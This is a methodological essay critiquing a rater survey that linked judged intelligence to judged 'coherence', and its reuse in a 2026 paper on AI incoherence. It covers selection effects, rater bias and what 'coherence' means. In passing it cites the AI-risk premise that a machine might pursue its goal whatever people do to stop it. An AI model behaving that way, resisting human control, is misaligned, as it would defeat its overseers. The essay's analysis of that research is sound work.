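The same arithmetic applies to language models. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from one model, o4-mini, to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaged them in groups of different sizes. Averaging reduced the random variation in proportion to the size of the group but didn't reduce the consistent error.

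Raters who disagree widely about coherence can still share a mistake. In the illustration above, the common ordering accounts for only 20% of the variation in each coherence list but 60% of the variation in the average. Averaging strengthens whatever the raters have in common, whether knowledge or a misunderstanding, so a shared habit too slight to notice in any single list could shape the final ranking. A shared interpretation of the question can explain a consistent negative correlation, which independent noise does not.

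The raters have similar backgrounds, so they are more likely to share mistakes. The standard error doesn't estimate how much the averages would change if the raters were zoologists and civil servants, who might know more about sloths and government departments. If that group produced the same trend, it would be less likely to come from a habit peculiar to machine learning researchers, though it could still come from one common to most educated people.

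In its summary of the 2026 paper that reuses the original lists, Anthropic reports that smarter entities are "subjectively judged" to behave less coherently. The lists can support little more than that. In the paper, Hägele and colleagues present the survey alongside experiments on language models as evidence that more intelligent systems are often more incoherent. Because that claim is about the systems themselves, the survey supports it only if the raters' shared opinions are accurate.

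They were more careful about sample size in the experiments. To find out how many answers they needed from a model, they took 100 answers per question from o3-mini and repeatedly drew random samples from them. The estimates stabilized with around 30 answers. One could resample the survey's raters in a similar way, but with only five or six in each group, this would mostly show how much the result depended on each rater.

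### How fame can create a correlation

A commenter on the survey raised a different objection to the result for organizations. People tend to list institutions they have heard of, and an institution may become well known either for being intelligent or for pursuing its purpose consistently. Intelligence and coherence could then be inversely related among the listed institutions even if they were unrelated among institutions in general.

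This is a selection effect, often called Berkson's paradox after the researcher who described it in 1946. *Jumping to Conclusions* illustrates it with volleyball. Height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population, but short people who can't jump don't play competitively, so the shorter players on a good team are likely to be the better jumpers.

FlowingData's *fake correlation* (2015) describes a similar simulation with actors. Each aspiring actor receives independent scores for looks and talent, and casting directors hire those with the highest totals. Looks and talent are inversely related among the actors hired, although they are unrelated among all the aspiring actors.

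To apply this to institutions, suppose thousands of them are scored for intelligence and coherence on an IQ-style scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The two scores are independent and normally distributed. The 10% with the highest totals become famous, which takes a total of about 227. An institution with 140 for intelligence and 90 for coherence becomes famous, and so does one with the scores reversed. One with 110 for both stays obscure, although above average on each.

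The resulting correlation depends on how selection changes the spread of the sum of the two scores and the spread of their difference. Before selection, the sum and the difference have the same variance. Keeping the top 10% leaves only high totals, which reduces the variance of the sum to about 17% of its original value. The variance of the difference stays the same, because an institution with a high total can lean either way. The correlation between the two traits is the variance of the sum minus the variance of the difference, divided by the two variances added together:

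(0.17 − 1) / (0.17 + 1) ≈ −0.71.

*Negative correlation introduced by success* (2017), which also uses two traits distributed like IQ scores, reports that the correlation becomes more negative as the required total rises. The same calculation for other cutoffs gives:

| Share of institutions kept | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Top half | −0.47 |
| Top 10% | −0.71 |
| Top 1% | −0.82 |

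Selection can therefore produce a strong trend even if the raters misjudge nothing. The trend would be real among the famous institutions, but it would not show that making an institution more intelligent tends to make it less coherent.

The correlation of −0.71 is probably too strong for the survey, because it assumes that fame depends only on intelligence and coherence. Institutions can also be famous because they are large, old or powerful. If such unrelated factors add as much variation to fame as the two traits combined, the correlation among the most famous 10% is only about −0.26.

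Even the direction of the selection bias is uncertain, since some institutions become famous for their chaos. If the list's writer mostly thought of brilliant institutions and disastrous ones, the selection would favor intelligence and incoherence and create a positive correlation between intelligence and coherence. The US Congress is probably on the list because it governs a powerful country, which would make it well known however intelligent or coherent it was. Selection bias is a possible cause of the result for organizations, but nobody has shown that it was the main one.

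The commenter didn't think selection explained the result for animals and plants, and attributed that result to what raters understood by "coherence". The distinction seems right, because people know about oak trees and ants from seeing them, and an ant doesn't have to be clever or consistent to be familiar.

Survival might select organisms in a somewhat similar way. A species with little intelligence may not survive self-defeating behavior, while an intelligent one may recover from its mistakes, so species that are neither intelligent nor coherent may die out. But the inverse relationship would then be a fact about living things rather than a result of which ones the list's writer remembered.

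The objection may apply to people and models more than the commenter suggested, because Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known ones. People can become famous through exceptional ability or by devoting themselves to one aim for decades, so selecting for fame could easily make intelligence and coherence look opposed among the people chosen.

Yet the reader who examined the people separately found little support for a negative trend. Perhaps the selection was weak because people become famous for so many other reasons, or it may have hidden a positive relationship. With the strict cutoff in the example, a correlation of 0.71 in the whole population would disappear among the top 10%.

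Researchers had presumably heard of models such as GPT-3 and AlphaGo because they were impressive. A weak model has to become well known for some other reason, which could be that it is simple and dependable, as the linear CIFAR-10 classifier suggests. If weak models become well known only when they are dependable, while strong ones become well known anyway, the weak models on the list will look more coherent. But the request for models "of diverse capability" encouraged the writer to include weak models that might not otherwise have come to mind, so the selection was less severe than in the example of the top 10%.

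Choosing organizations at random from a register of companies or charities would avoid the problem, but the raters would know nothing about most of them. Sohl-Dickstein suggests asking a broader group of people for entities, or collecting them in some other systematic way. A broader group would reduce the influence of one person's memory, but everyone recalls famous names more easily.

### Narrow ranges and related entities

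The list of people also covers a narrow range of judged intelligence, which tends to hide a correlation. Suppose intelligence and coherence have a correlation of −0.5 among people in general. If both are normally distributed and the list includes only the more intelligent half, the correlation weakens to about −0.33.

Noise in the rankings would weaken the correlation further. With the reliabilities in the earlier illustration, −0.33 would become about −0.24, and the weakening was probably greater here because the raters probably agreed less about a group of similar people than about the full list. For 15 people, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of 0.27, so a real decline of this size could easily be missed. The lack of a clear trend among the people is therefore weak evidence for the reader's suggestion that the relationship changes near the top of the human range.

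Including related species can make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. If a list contains five ants and five apes, and raters judge every ape smarter and less coherent than every ant, the plot has ten points sloping downward. But the ants are alike because they inherited much of their behavior from common ancestors, and the same is true of the apes. The ten points may amount to little more than one comparison between ants and apes. The plot of living creatures has an extreme form of this problem, because it shows each person as a separate point even though they all belong to one species.

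Companies and AI systems also have something like relatives, because companies copy one another's management structures and AI developers reuse one another's methods. Raters can make the members of a group seem even more alike by judging them all at once, as a hurried rater might do with the insects on the list.

Chance can more easily produce a trend when the entities are related. With 30 unrelated entities, the standard deviation of a chance correlation is about 0.19. If the same 30 entities amount to only five independent cases, it is about 0.5, and a correlation of −0.6 would not be surprising. Adding more ants would not help, but adding an octopus or a crow might, because each belongs to a lineage that developed complex behavior largely separately from apes.

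## Whether raters judged coherence or simplicity and predictability

The coherence raters may have shared an interpretation that Sohl-Dickstein did not intend. Several critics of the survey think the raters took "coherent" to mean something like "easy to describe". If so, simple organisms may have ranked above people because a few sentences can summarize what a tree or an ant does, rather than because they pursue their goals more consistently.

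### Three questions in one

The first part of the coherence question was about fitting a single fixed utility function, the second about having self-consistent goals, and the third about not undermining oneself. The same entity can do well on one part and badly on another:

- A woman devotes her twenties to the piano, loses interest, and becomes an equally devoted surgeon. She does badly on the first part because what she was maximizing changed. But her goals never conflicted, and she sabotaged neither career.
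- A man resolves every January to train for a marathon and gives up every February. Wanting to run a marathon is a perfectly consistent goal, but he keeps defeating it.
- A rock does perfectly on the third part because it does nothing at all. It isn't clear that the other two parts apply to it.

The marathon runner resembles an example from a 2026 forum discussion of the paper by Hägele and colleagues, which uses "incoherence" in another sense. A commenter there argued that the survey's question merges at least two notions. According to the commenter, the first two parts of the question make people think of an agent that wants one specific, well-defined thing, and this is the main reason a thermostat seems more coherent than Google. If raters judged whether an agent wants one such thing, the survey would show only that more intelligent agents can pursue complicated goals that have little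 to do with one another, which is unsurprising.

The commenter thinks the third part instead concerns whether an entity's parts push in the same direction or cancel one another out. An agent could have very convoluted values and still do well on this part. It could also change its mind about what it values, as intelligent agents often do, without working against itself.

Even the third part leaves some cases that a rater could reasonably have counted either way. Another participant in the discussion described a student who learns theorems from a textbook without seeing how they relate to the rest of mathematics. The student can now solve the exercises, so he is more capable, but his knowledge is less well integrated than before. The commenter called this a missed opportunity, because the new theorems don't interfere with anything the student already knew.

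### Four things a rater might have judged

The critics' examples suggest four different traits that a rater might have had in mind:

- **Goal pursuit:** the entity keeps working toward the same result when circumstances change, by changing what it does.
- **Predictability:** an observer can tell in advance what the entity will do.
- **Brevity:** a short description covers the entity's behavior.
- **No visible self-sabotage:** an observer doesn't see the entity undo its own work.

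Coherence, simplicity and predictability often occur together, but they don't have to. A weak chess player can predict that a strong program will win but not which move it will make next, so the program can pursue a goal coherently without being predictable to him in its individual moves. A fair coin is simple enough to describe completely in one sentence, but nobody can predict the next toss. A railway that runs on time is predictable to anyone with the timetable, but it isn't simple if the timetable fills a book.

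Sohl-Dickstein uses the thermostat as his example of extreme coherence at low intelligence. A commenter on the survey objected that a thermostat only responds to a stimulus, and that this looks like pursuing a goal only in the narrow range of situations where the response works. If someone opens a window in January, the thermostat turns on the heating and leaves it on, whereas a person who wanted a warm room might shut the window or call for help.

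The commenter compared it to the robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, which moves forward a little at a time and sweeps its surroundings with a camera. If the blue in the image passes a threshold, the robot fires a laser at the blue area and moves on. Someone watching would conclude that its goal is to destroy blue objects, perhaps because it is a surgical robot and a dye has marked the cancer cells blue. But it would also fire at a blue hologram, which a laser can't destroy, and then move on. The robot follows a rule about what to shoot, and it stops appearing to have a goal whenever following the rule doesn't remove anything blue.

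Another commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it needs water. The commenter suggested that it still feels coherent because a model of an oak tree is simpler than a model of a rat, which might learn to use the lever.

A reader replied that the test was unfair because a tree can barely move, and asked whether a tree could learn to control a dispenser by sending sap to a particular branch. The reader then found a review of experiments on learning in plants, most of which used *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when shaken. Many of the experiments had found no learning, and the positive results apparently failed to replicate. The reader guessed that the tree would not learn to water itself even if it had direct control.

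The table applies the four traits to these examples and to four others from the critics. The entries are rough judgments, not survey data.

| Example | Goal pursuit | Predictable | Brief description | No visible self-sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Within narrow limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot that shoots at anything blue | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Oak tree offered a lever | No | Yes | Fairly | Yes |
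| Ant circling on a misplaced trail | No | Yes, if one can see the trail | Fairly | No |
| Ball rolling downhill | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Rock | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person heating a room with the window open | Often | Less so | No | No |

A rater who looked for goal pursuit would put the person near the top and the rock at the bottom, while one who looked for predictability or a brief description would roughly reverse that order. A rater who looked for an absence of visible self-sabotage would also rank the rock above the person, though a simple creature such as the ant can fail this test too. Three of the four interpretations would therefore tend to produce the survey's result for living creatures, even if the raters thought people were better than trees at pursuing goals.

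A rater who looked for goal pursuit might still rank people fairly low, because people abandon and forget their goals. But that rater would have no reason to rank an oak tree high.

### How a utility function can fit any behavior

Taken literally, the first part of the coherence question doesn't distinguish between entities, although it looks like the most exact part. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* describes AI researcher Rohin Shah's argument that any behavior maximizes some utility function, even that of a robot that just twitches.

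Suppose the robot can twitch or stay still in each of three seconds, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. It twitches, stays still, and twitches again. If we give that history a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0, the robot has achieved the highest possible score. The same method would have worked for any of the other histories.

The method also covers what an entity would do in situations that never arise. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Then define

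U(h, a) = 1 if the entity would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The entity scores 1 at every step, and an entity that acted differently would score 0 at the steps where it did. If a single departure could let the entity last longer and collect more points in total, the function must also give 0 for every step after the first departure.

The method works because it lets "outcome" mean an entire history. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If an outcome is just where she is and how much money she has, she has paid twice to end up where she started, but if it includes having been to Paris, she has paid for a holiday. The more detail an outcome can include, the easier it is to find a preference that justifies the behavior. AI Impacts' *What do coherence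 arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* says more generally that an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above any other.

All 60 entities would therefore tie for first place on a literal reading of the first part. The raters had to rank them anyway, so they needed some further standard, such as how simple or natural the utility function is. A ball rolling downhill does well by that standard, because physicists can describe it as minimizing its potential energy. A commenter on the survey used this example to argue that people will find simple systems easier to describe with a utility function than complex ones. If the raters used that standard, they answered the first part by judging how briefly each entity's utility function could be stated.

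One reply to Shah suggests making the idea of fitting a utility function less empty by counting two histories as the same outcome unless something in the world is likely to care about the difference. Nobody cares exactly when the robot twitches, so the robot would get no credit for achieving its particular pattern of twitches.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* instead calls a system goal-directed if treating it as a utility maximizer gives the shortest or most efficient way to predict it. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over can predict a twitching robot. A program that models the whole world and picks the action with the highest utility, where the utility is 1 for whatever the twitching really causes, would be much longer and predict no better. But for a chess program, asking what one would do to win is usually a better way to predict the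 next move than working through the source code by hand.

Efficiency depends partly on the observer. Shah answered that many people without technical training can best predict their laptops by treating them as if they had goals, and asked whether these people should worry about their laptops taking over the world. The length of the shortest program is less subjective, because changing the programming language changes it by at most a fixed amount.

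The proposal shows how two raters could take the first part seriously and still put the same entity at opposite ends of the list. "The oak tree grows toward the light" describes much of what an oak tree does, so a rater who asks whether a goal fits the behavior would rank the tree high. Another rater might ask whether a goal is needed to explain the behavior, decide that an account of cells and hormones predicts it equally well, and rank the tree low. The wording, "how well can the entity's behavior be explained", allows both interpretations.

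### The rock and the parked cars

Expected utility theory, the mathematical theory behind utility functions, also has requirements that the survey question leaves out. One is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A commenter pointed out that a rock might seem to pursue a consistent goal in the everyday sense but lacks complete preferences. It doesn't prefer a one-in-ten chance of being moved to a certainty of being painted, or the other way around.

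Someone could argue that the rock is coherent because it is indifferent between all options, which technically makes its preferences complete. Every outcome then has the same utility, so the rock maximizes utility by lying still. The objection that the rock has no preferences at all works only if indifference requires the ability to prefer one option. So the theory doesn't settle whether a rock is perfectly coherent or not an agent at all, and raters presumably had the same difficulty with the oak tree.

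Grace argues that coherence depends on what happens inside an entity as well as on its behavior. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars behave the same way, but only the second contains a conflict, and that car will probably drive off when the couple settles it.

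She also describes an automated assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week for less access than it originally had for $5. An outside observer could explain this by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to things. But if it really wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs them differently at each step, its choices undermine its own goals.

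The survey's raters could learn about the internal conflicts of some entities much more easily than those of others. They knew from their own experience that a person can want two incompatible things, and they could read about disputes in the US Congress. They had no similar way to learn about an ant's internal conflicts, if it has any, so these would seldom have lowered its coherence rating.

### Rival explanations of the correlation

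If the raters did respond to something other than goal pursuit, it would still be unclear why that quality should fall as intelligence rises. The critics and Sohl-Dickstein himself offer several explanations.

One commenter suggested that more intelligent agents have more options. A person who heats a room with the window open seems disorganized because she could have shut it, but a thermostat doing the same doesn't, because it can't shut windows. As options multiply, the best available action improves faster than the typical choice, so mistakes look more like disarray than inability.

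For example, if the value of each action is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best of 2 actions is worth 67 on average, the best of 9 is worth 90, and the best of 99 is worth 99. An agent that chooses blindly gets 50 on average, so its shortfall grows from 17 to 40 to 49 as it gets more options, although it has not become any more careless. Other commenters made the same point about an amoeba, which can't be very incoherent because it can do so little, and about an infant, whose few actions nearly all serve to get food or sleep.

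Another explanation is that people judge an entity by imagining it in the places where they expect to find it. If more intelligent entities have more goals and live in more kinds of places, they will behave in more varied ways. Observers may mistake this variety for incoherence, even if the entities pursue each goal very competently.

A critic of this idea replied that simple things aren't confined to fewer environments than complex ones. Amoebas live wherever people do, sometimes inside them, and also at the bottom of ponds. Ants have spread across much more of the world than sloths, and even a single ant leaves the nursery to forage and fight, while a sloth moves from branch to branch. Thermostats work in space probes beyond Pluto. ResNet-18 is small and fast, so it probably runs in more places than CLIP, especially on small computers built into other devices. The critic thought the real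 difference was in how complex the behavior is. Complex behavior takes more resources, but it is worthwhile for people because it gives them much more power over their surroundings than it could give an amoeba.

This is a good but incomplete answer to the claim about environments. Thermostats are found in many places, but each one usually stays on one wall, and a rater asked about "a thermostat" would probably picture it there. The comparison of the ant and the sloth is more convincing because it concerns individual animals. The reply also doesn't address the half of the explanation about goals, since an entity can have many goals without living in many places.

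Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the third possibility, that people may have trouble understanding the plans of intelligent entities, so that well-motivated actions look incoherent to them. He suggested that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but that people understand fewer of a crow's actions. For example, a crow that drops a stone into a tube of water looks silly until the observer notices that this raises the water toward a piece of food.

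The explanations differ in whether the intelligent entity is really less coherent and in what would test them:

| Explanation | Is the entity really less coherent? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More options | Perhaps: it falls further short of its best | With fewer options, its mistakes look less like disarray |
| More goals and settings | Not necessarily | Judged on one goal in one setting, it ranks higher |
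| Plans the observer can't follow | No | Raters who know it well rank it higher |

The survey can't properly separate judgments of coherence from judgments of simplicity or predictability. It recorded one position per entity from each rater, but not the rater's reasons, how well they knew the entity or which situations they pictured. All three explanations predict that smarter entities will rank as less coherent.

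AlphaGo apparently ranked below the linear CIFAR-10 classifier for coherence. Having more goals and settings can't explain this, because AlphaGo has one goal and plays on one kind of board. It has hundreds of possible moves at the start of a game, and many of its moves are hard for people to follow, which fits either of the other explanations. The classifier's simplicity would also account for the ranks. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one comparison between two noisy ranks.

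If people can't follow the plans of intelligent entities, the trend should be weaker for things the raters understood well. All the raters knew modern machine learning models, but one reader described the correlation as strong for both models and living creatures. This is only weak evidence against the third explanation, since someone can know exactly how a network is built and still not understand why it gave a particular answer.

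The commenter who proposed the first two explanations thought they applied best to comparisons between species, between categories, and perhaps between AI models. They were less sure that the explanations apply to comparisons between people or between organizations, whose options and surroundings are more alike. This roughly matches the survey, which found weak evidence for a trend among the people ranked, but the narrow range of people on the list could also explain that result.

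Sohl-Dickstein proposes an experiment that deliberately varies the definition of coherence. He thinks finding one simple wording that raters agree on wouldn't be enough, because researchers would also want to know how each interpretation changes the relationship with intelligence. They could ask one group of raters about goal pursuit, another about predictability, and so on. If higher judged intelligence went with less predictability but not with less goal pursuit, the critics would be largely right. If all four traits declined as judged intelligence rose, the hot mess hypothesis would look much stronger.

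He also suggests a measure for living things that doesn't rely on raters' impressions. One would identify a resource that limits an organism, such as food or time, and estimate how much of it goes to activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction. An observer could add up a crow's hours without understanding its plans, but would have to decide what each hour was for. He lists play among the cases without a clear answer. If play counts as waste, animals that learn a lot while young will look incoherent because they play, even though playing is how they become capable.

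### Whether the raters judged something real

Some people who reject the survey's conclusions accept much of the ranking. In the 2026 discussion, the participant who described the textbook theorems thought the raters were talking about something meaningful, and probably agreed with most of their judgments. As an example, the participant said Google is more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees but less coherent, meaning that it is less well orchestrated and makes its internal trade-offs less efficiently.

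Brevity and predictability do not fully explain that example. A large company takes longer to describe than a small one, but it can also undermine itself, as when two departments build rival products or one sells what another is trying to phase out. The third part of the question was meant to capture this behavior. The simplicity criticism is therefore probably strongest for oak trees, ants and image classifiers, and weaker for organizations such as the US Congress, whose members openly work against one another.

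Sohl-Dickstein's general defense is that the argument for AI risk relies on the same loose concepts as his question. That is a fair reply to critics who object only to vagueness. But the prediction that a machine will pursue its goal whatever people do to stop it is specifically about goal pursuit, and a rater who put the oak tree above a person for being simple was judging simplicity instead.

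## What raters already believed, and how a survey can allow for it

Sohl-Dickstein gave his raters 60 names to sort, with no description or record of what any of the entities does, so a rater judging "US Congress" or "GPT-3" had to rely on memory. Some of what the raters remembered was real knowledge, since they had all done research on brains or machine learning. The rest probably came from the entities' reputation and familiarity, and from the raters' general opinions about AI.

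### What the safeguards leave in place

Sohl-Dickstein's safeguards did not change what the raters already believed. A coherence rater who thought that clever things are usually disorganized could still rank the entities she considered clever as less coherent.

One or two raters like her would be enough to create a trend. The earlier illustration assumed that two people's intelligence rankings have an average correlation of 0.7. Under the same assumption, if one of the six coherence raters reversed her private intelligence ranking and the other five sorted at random, the correlation between average intelligence and average coherence would be about −0.33. With two such raters, it would be about −0.59. Nobody knows whether any rater did this, because Sohl-Dickstein didn't ask the raters about their beliefs.

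| What a rater might bring | Do separate groups remove its effect on the correlation? |
|---|---|
| A wish to make the two rankings fit together | Yes |
| One person's dislike of a particular entity | Mostly, because it affects only one of the two rankings |
| A dislike that most people share | No |
| A theory that clever things are disorganized | No |
| An opinion that machines only imitate intelligence | No |

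These beliefs don't all favor the hot mess hypothesis. If both groups disliked the same companies and ranked them low for that reason, the two rankings would become more alike, which would partly hide a negative trend. A general opinion about machines could help explain GPT-3's low rank, but not a trend among the models.

### Surveys that recorded raters' beliefs

Psychologists have asked much larger groups to compare minds. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) analyzed 2,399 completed online surveys from 2,040 people. The respondents compared 13 characters, including a frog, a pet dog, a chimpanzee, a baby, several adults, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters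 on a five-point scale.

Gray, Gray and Wegner divided their respondents in nine ways, including by age, religious belief, political party and dog ownership, and compared the ratings of each half (*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, 2007). Of 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant. About 12 would be significant at the usual 5% threshold even if none of the divisions mattered, so many of the 23 may be due to chance.

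Some of the differences, however, followed raters' religious beliefs and politics. People who believed more strongly in an afterlife rated seven of the living characters, including themselves, lower on abilities such as planning and self-control, and rated God higher. Republicans rated the robot, Kismet, lower on these abilities than Democrats did. A rater's party has no obvious bearing on what Kismet can do, and everyone had seen the same photograph and description of it.

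A repeat of the 2023 survey could ask raters, before they sort anything, how dangerous they think advanced AI is and whether they expect intelligent things to be consistent. If raters with opposite views produced the same trend, it would be harder to attribute the trend to those views. Six coherence raters would be too few for this comparison, because even an equal split would leave only three people in each group.

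The results of Gray and colleagues also suggest that wording could reverse the correlation. They found that the 18 mental capacities fell into two groups, which they called Experience (hunger, fear, pain and so on) and Agency (self-control, memory, planning and so on). Each capacity has a loading on each group, which measures how closely it follows that group's pattern across the characters. The two patterns are uncorrelated with each other, so one can estimate the correlation between two capacities by multiplying their loadings on each pattern and adding the results. For thought (0.68 and 0.73) and self-control (0.18 and 0.97), this gives

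0.68 × 0.18 + 0.73 × 0.97 ≈ 0.83.

The same calculation gives about 0.97 for thought and planning, which the researchers described to respondents as making plans and working toward a goal. So the characters that people judged more capable of thinking were also judged more capable of restraining themselves and pursuing goals. Sohl-Dickstein's raters, by contrast, tended to judge more intelligent entities as less coherent.

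The two results are compatible. Gray and colleagues asked what a character is capable of, while Sohl-Dickstein asked how well an entity's behavior fits a set of goals. A person can be very capable of self-control without using it. Gray's 13 characters also included a fetus, a dead woman and a man in a persistent vegetative state, who would rank low for almost any mental ability. But if a modest change in the question or the list can turn a negative correlation into a strongly positive one, the 2023 trend can't be a general fact about how people see intelligent entities.

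### Who is asked

Sohl-Dickstein chose people who knew machine learning well, but people with similar expertise can judge the same system very differently. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers in fields such as language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science. Of the 303 who completed the survey between November 2024 and January 2025, 29% agreed that the language systems of the time were intelligent.

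About 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers considered the systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers did not. Respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely to say that it already existed.

These groups largely agreed on what intelligence is. More than 80% of all respondents chose generalization, adaptability and reasoning as criteria, and these choices didn't differ significantly by career stage or field. A precise definition of intelligence might therefore leave much of the disagreement about language models unresolved, because people can accept the same criteria and still disagree about whether a system meets them.

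Højer and colleagues also asked 303 researchers which of a range of living and artificial things they considered intelligent. Language systems came between ants and amoebas. This makes it seem less likely that GPT-3's low rank in 2023 was peculiar to the five people who rated it, although the researchers were answering a yes-or-no question about newer systems. Their agreement doesn't show that the ranking is accurate, since many researchers may share a reluctance to call software intelligent.

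Sohl-Dickstein's raters all had a doctorate or were working toward one, so the group may have mixed people from career stages whose answers differ widely. Only five people rated intelligence, so replacing two students with two professors could noticeably lower the average position of every language model. A larger survey could report a separate ranking for each career stage.

When Højer and colleagues asked informed respondents what current language systems lack, only 53% selected embodiment, defined as being situated in a physical environment. This is puzzling, but perhaps the others thought embodiment was irrelevant or too obvious to mention.

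### Descriptions in place of names

Another approach is to hide the identity of what raters are judging. In AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), participants read summaries of how two primates (the squirrel monkey and the owl monkey) and two birds (the blue-and-yellow macaw and the grey parrot) behave in the wild. Where possible, the summaries left out details that would identify an animal as a bird or a primate, so that raters couldn't simply assume that monkeys are smarter than parrots. The questions also used the term "cognitive complexity" instead of "intelligence", because people attach many private meanings to "intelligence".

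The organization reports 83 participants, which seems to combine a panel of six with 77 online workers. The researchers started with 104 online workers and excluded those who had misunderstood the instructions. Sohl-Dickstein had no comparable check on whether his raters understood the coherence question.

Participants judged the squirrel monkey and the macaw, which have about twice as many neurons as the other two animals, to behave more intelligently overall. Most of the difference came from tool use, where these two scored about 3.6 points higher than the others. No two animals differed by more than 1.5 points in any other category. Participants did not consistently favor birds or primates.

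That result also shows the weakness of the method. Hiding the names protected the ratings from participants' beliefs about the animals, but the ratings then depended on what biologists had happened to record and how the researchers summarized it. The researchers had found no reports of owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools in the wild, so they treated both as not using tools, although grey parrots can use them in captivity. Scientists had also studied wild squirrel monkeys far more thoroughly than wild owl monkeys or grey parrots.

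Disguise would work better for some of the 2023 entities than for others. A writer could describe how a government department or a company makes decisions without naming it, but raters would soon recognize an oak tree from any useful description. The researchers could show raters samples of a machine learning model's output without naming the model, though a program that plays Go is easy to recognize.

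AI Impacts calls its own method noisy and unvalidated, but cites studies of people in which ratings correlated with a measured trait. In one, spouses' ratings of each other's intelligence had a correlation of 0.6 with scores on a mental ability test. In another, the correlation was 0.38 for ratings by strangers who had only watched a short video of the person reading from a script. So opinions can contain real information about intelligence, but nobody can yet check whether the same is true for coherence, which has no accepted test.

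A more elaborate way to limit the influence of raters' beliefs is to ask them narrow questions and combine the answers by a fixed rule. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) used expert answers about individual indicators to estimate how likely various systems are to be conscious. The starting probability, centered on one in six, was an explicit part of the calculation, so a reader who disagrees with it can see where it enters. For language models, six experts answered every question and ten more answered some of them. For chickens, only two experts gave complete responses. The researchers themselves answered the questions about humans and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

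A coherence survey could be split into narrower questions in the same way, such as whether an entity returns to a task after an interruption and how often it undoes its own work. Raters would find it harder to answer these from an overall impression, although someone would still have to decide how much each answer should count.

### What one question per rater cannot show

Keeping the two groups of raters separate also has a drawback. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, repeated the experiment by Gray and colleagues and found the same two groups of capacities, but disputed the original interpretation. Each respondent had compared many characters on only one capacity. If the people who judged joy and the people who judged pain ordered the characters similarly, that doesn't show that anyone regards joy and pain as closely related.

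Weisman and colleagues reversed the design to find out how people connect the capacities. Each participant in their first study judged either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities, and the researchers looked at which capacities the same person tended to grant or deny together. In the last of four studies, 431 people each judged one of 21 entities, from an adult human to a stapler. All four studies produced three groups of capacities, relating roughly to the body, the emotions and the intellect. Each of these groups included capacities from both of the earlier groups.

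Sohl-Dickstein presented his results as showing how people believe intelligence and coherence are related, but by Weisman and colleagues' reasoning, his design doesn't quite show this. The raters ranked smarter entities as less coherent, but each rater judged only one of the two attributes and may have had no opinion about how they are related. The rankings would be better evidence about the entities themselves if the raters had no such opinion.

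A survey could include a third group that judged both intelligence and coherence. If the trend were much stronger in that group than between the groups that judged only one, this would suggest that people have a theory connecting the two attributes and apply it when they think about both. If the trends were similar, the theory would either be weak or already be affecting people who answer only one question.

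### Sohl-Dickstein's proposed improvements

Sohl-Dickstein listed several changes that would make his pilot survey more convincing. Most of them address a particular fault.

| Proposed change | Fault it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Define the attributes more precisely | Raters interpret the question differently | Opinions about the entities |
| Give different groups different definitions of coherence | The trend may depend on one wording | Uncertainty about which wording matters for AI risk |
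| Recruit more varied raters | The raters share a background | Beliefs common to most educated people |
| Collect more entities, more systematically | The lists depend on fame and a few people's memories | Raters know little about obscure entities |
| Ask about more attributes | Coherence ratings may reflect general approval | Attributes that nobody thought to include |
| Preregister hypotheses and tests | Researchers can choose an analysis after seeing the results | Flaws in the questions |
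| Use pairwise comparisons | A rank depends on what else is in the list | Raters still see only names |

He suggests also asking raters about trustworthiness, benevolence and how much damage an entity can do, which would help detect a shared dislike. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, judgments such as liking a character or wanting to save it from destruction correlated with both groups of capacities, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.72. If raters in a new survey put the same entities at the bottom for both coherence and benevolence, some may have been ranking the entities by how much they disapproved of them.

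Preregistration matters because the 2023 data allow many analyses. A researcher could test people, other organisms, organizations and models separately, or all 60 entities together. If these were five independent tests and no real trend existed, at least one would reach the 5% significance threshold about 23% of the time. Naming one test in advance would keep the risk of a false positive at 5%.

All these changes would make the survey a better measure of opinion, but raters would still have only a name to judge by. Blind descriptions of behavior, like those AI Impacts used, would have to be added to his list.

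A search found no repeat of the survey with newer models or different raters. Hägele and colleagues only reuse the 2023 rankings, and a critic in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls it "unserious" to present them as a separate line of evidence. That seems too harsh, since Hägele and colleagues explain the survey's design in an appendix, but the rankings were already three years old and no stronger as evidence than when they were collected. Højer and colleagues partly check where language models rank for intelligence, but they did not ask about coherence.

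### Pairwise comparisons and Elo scores

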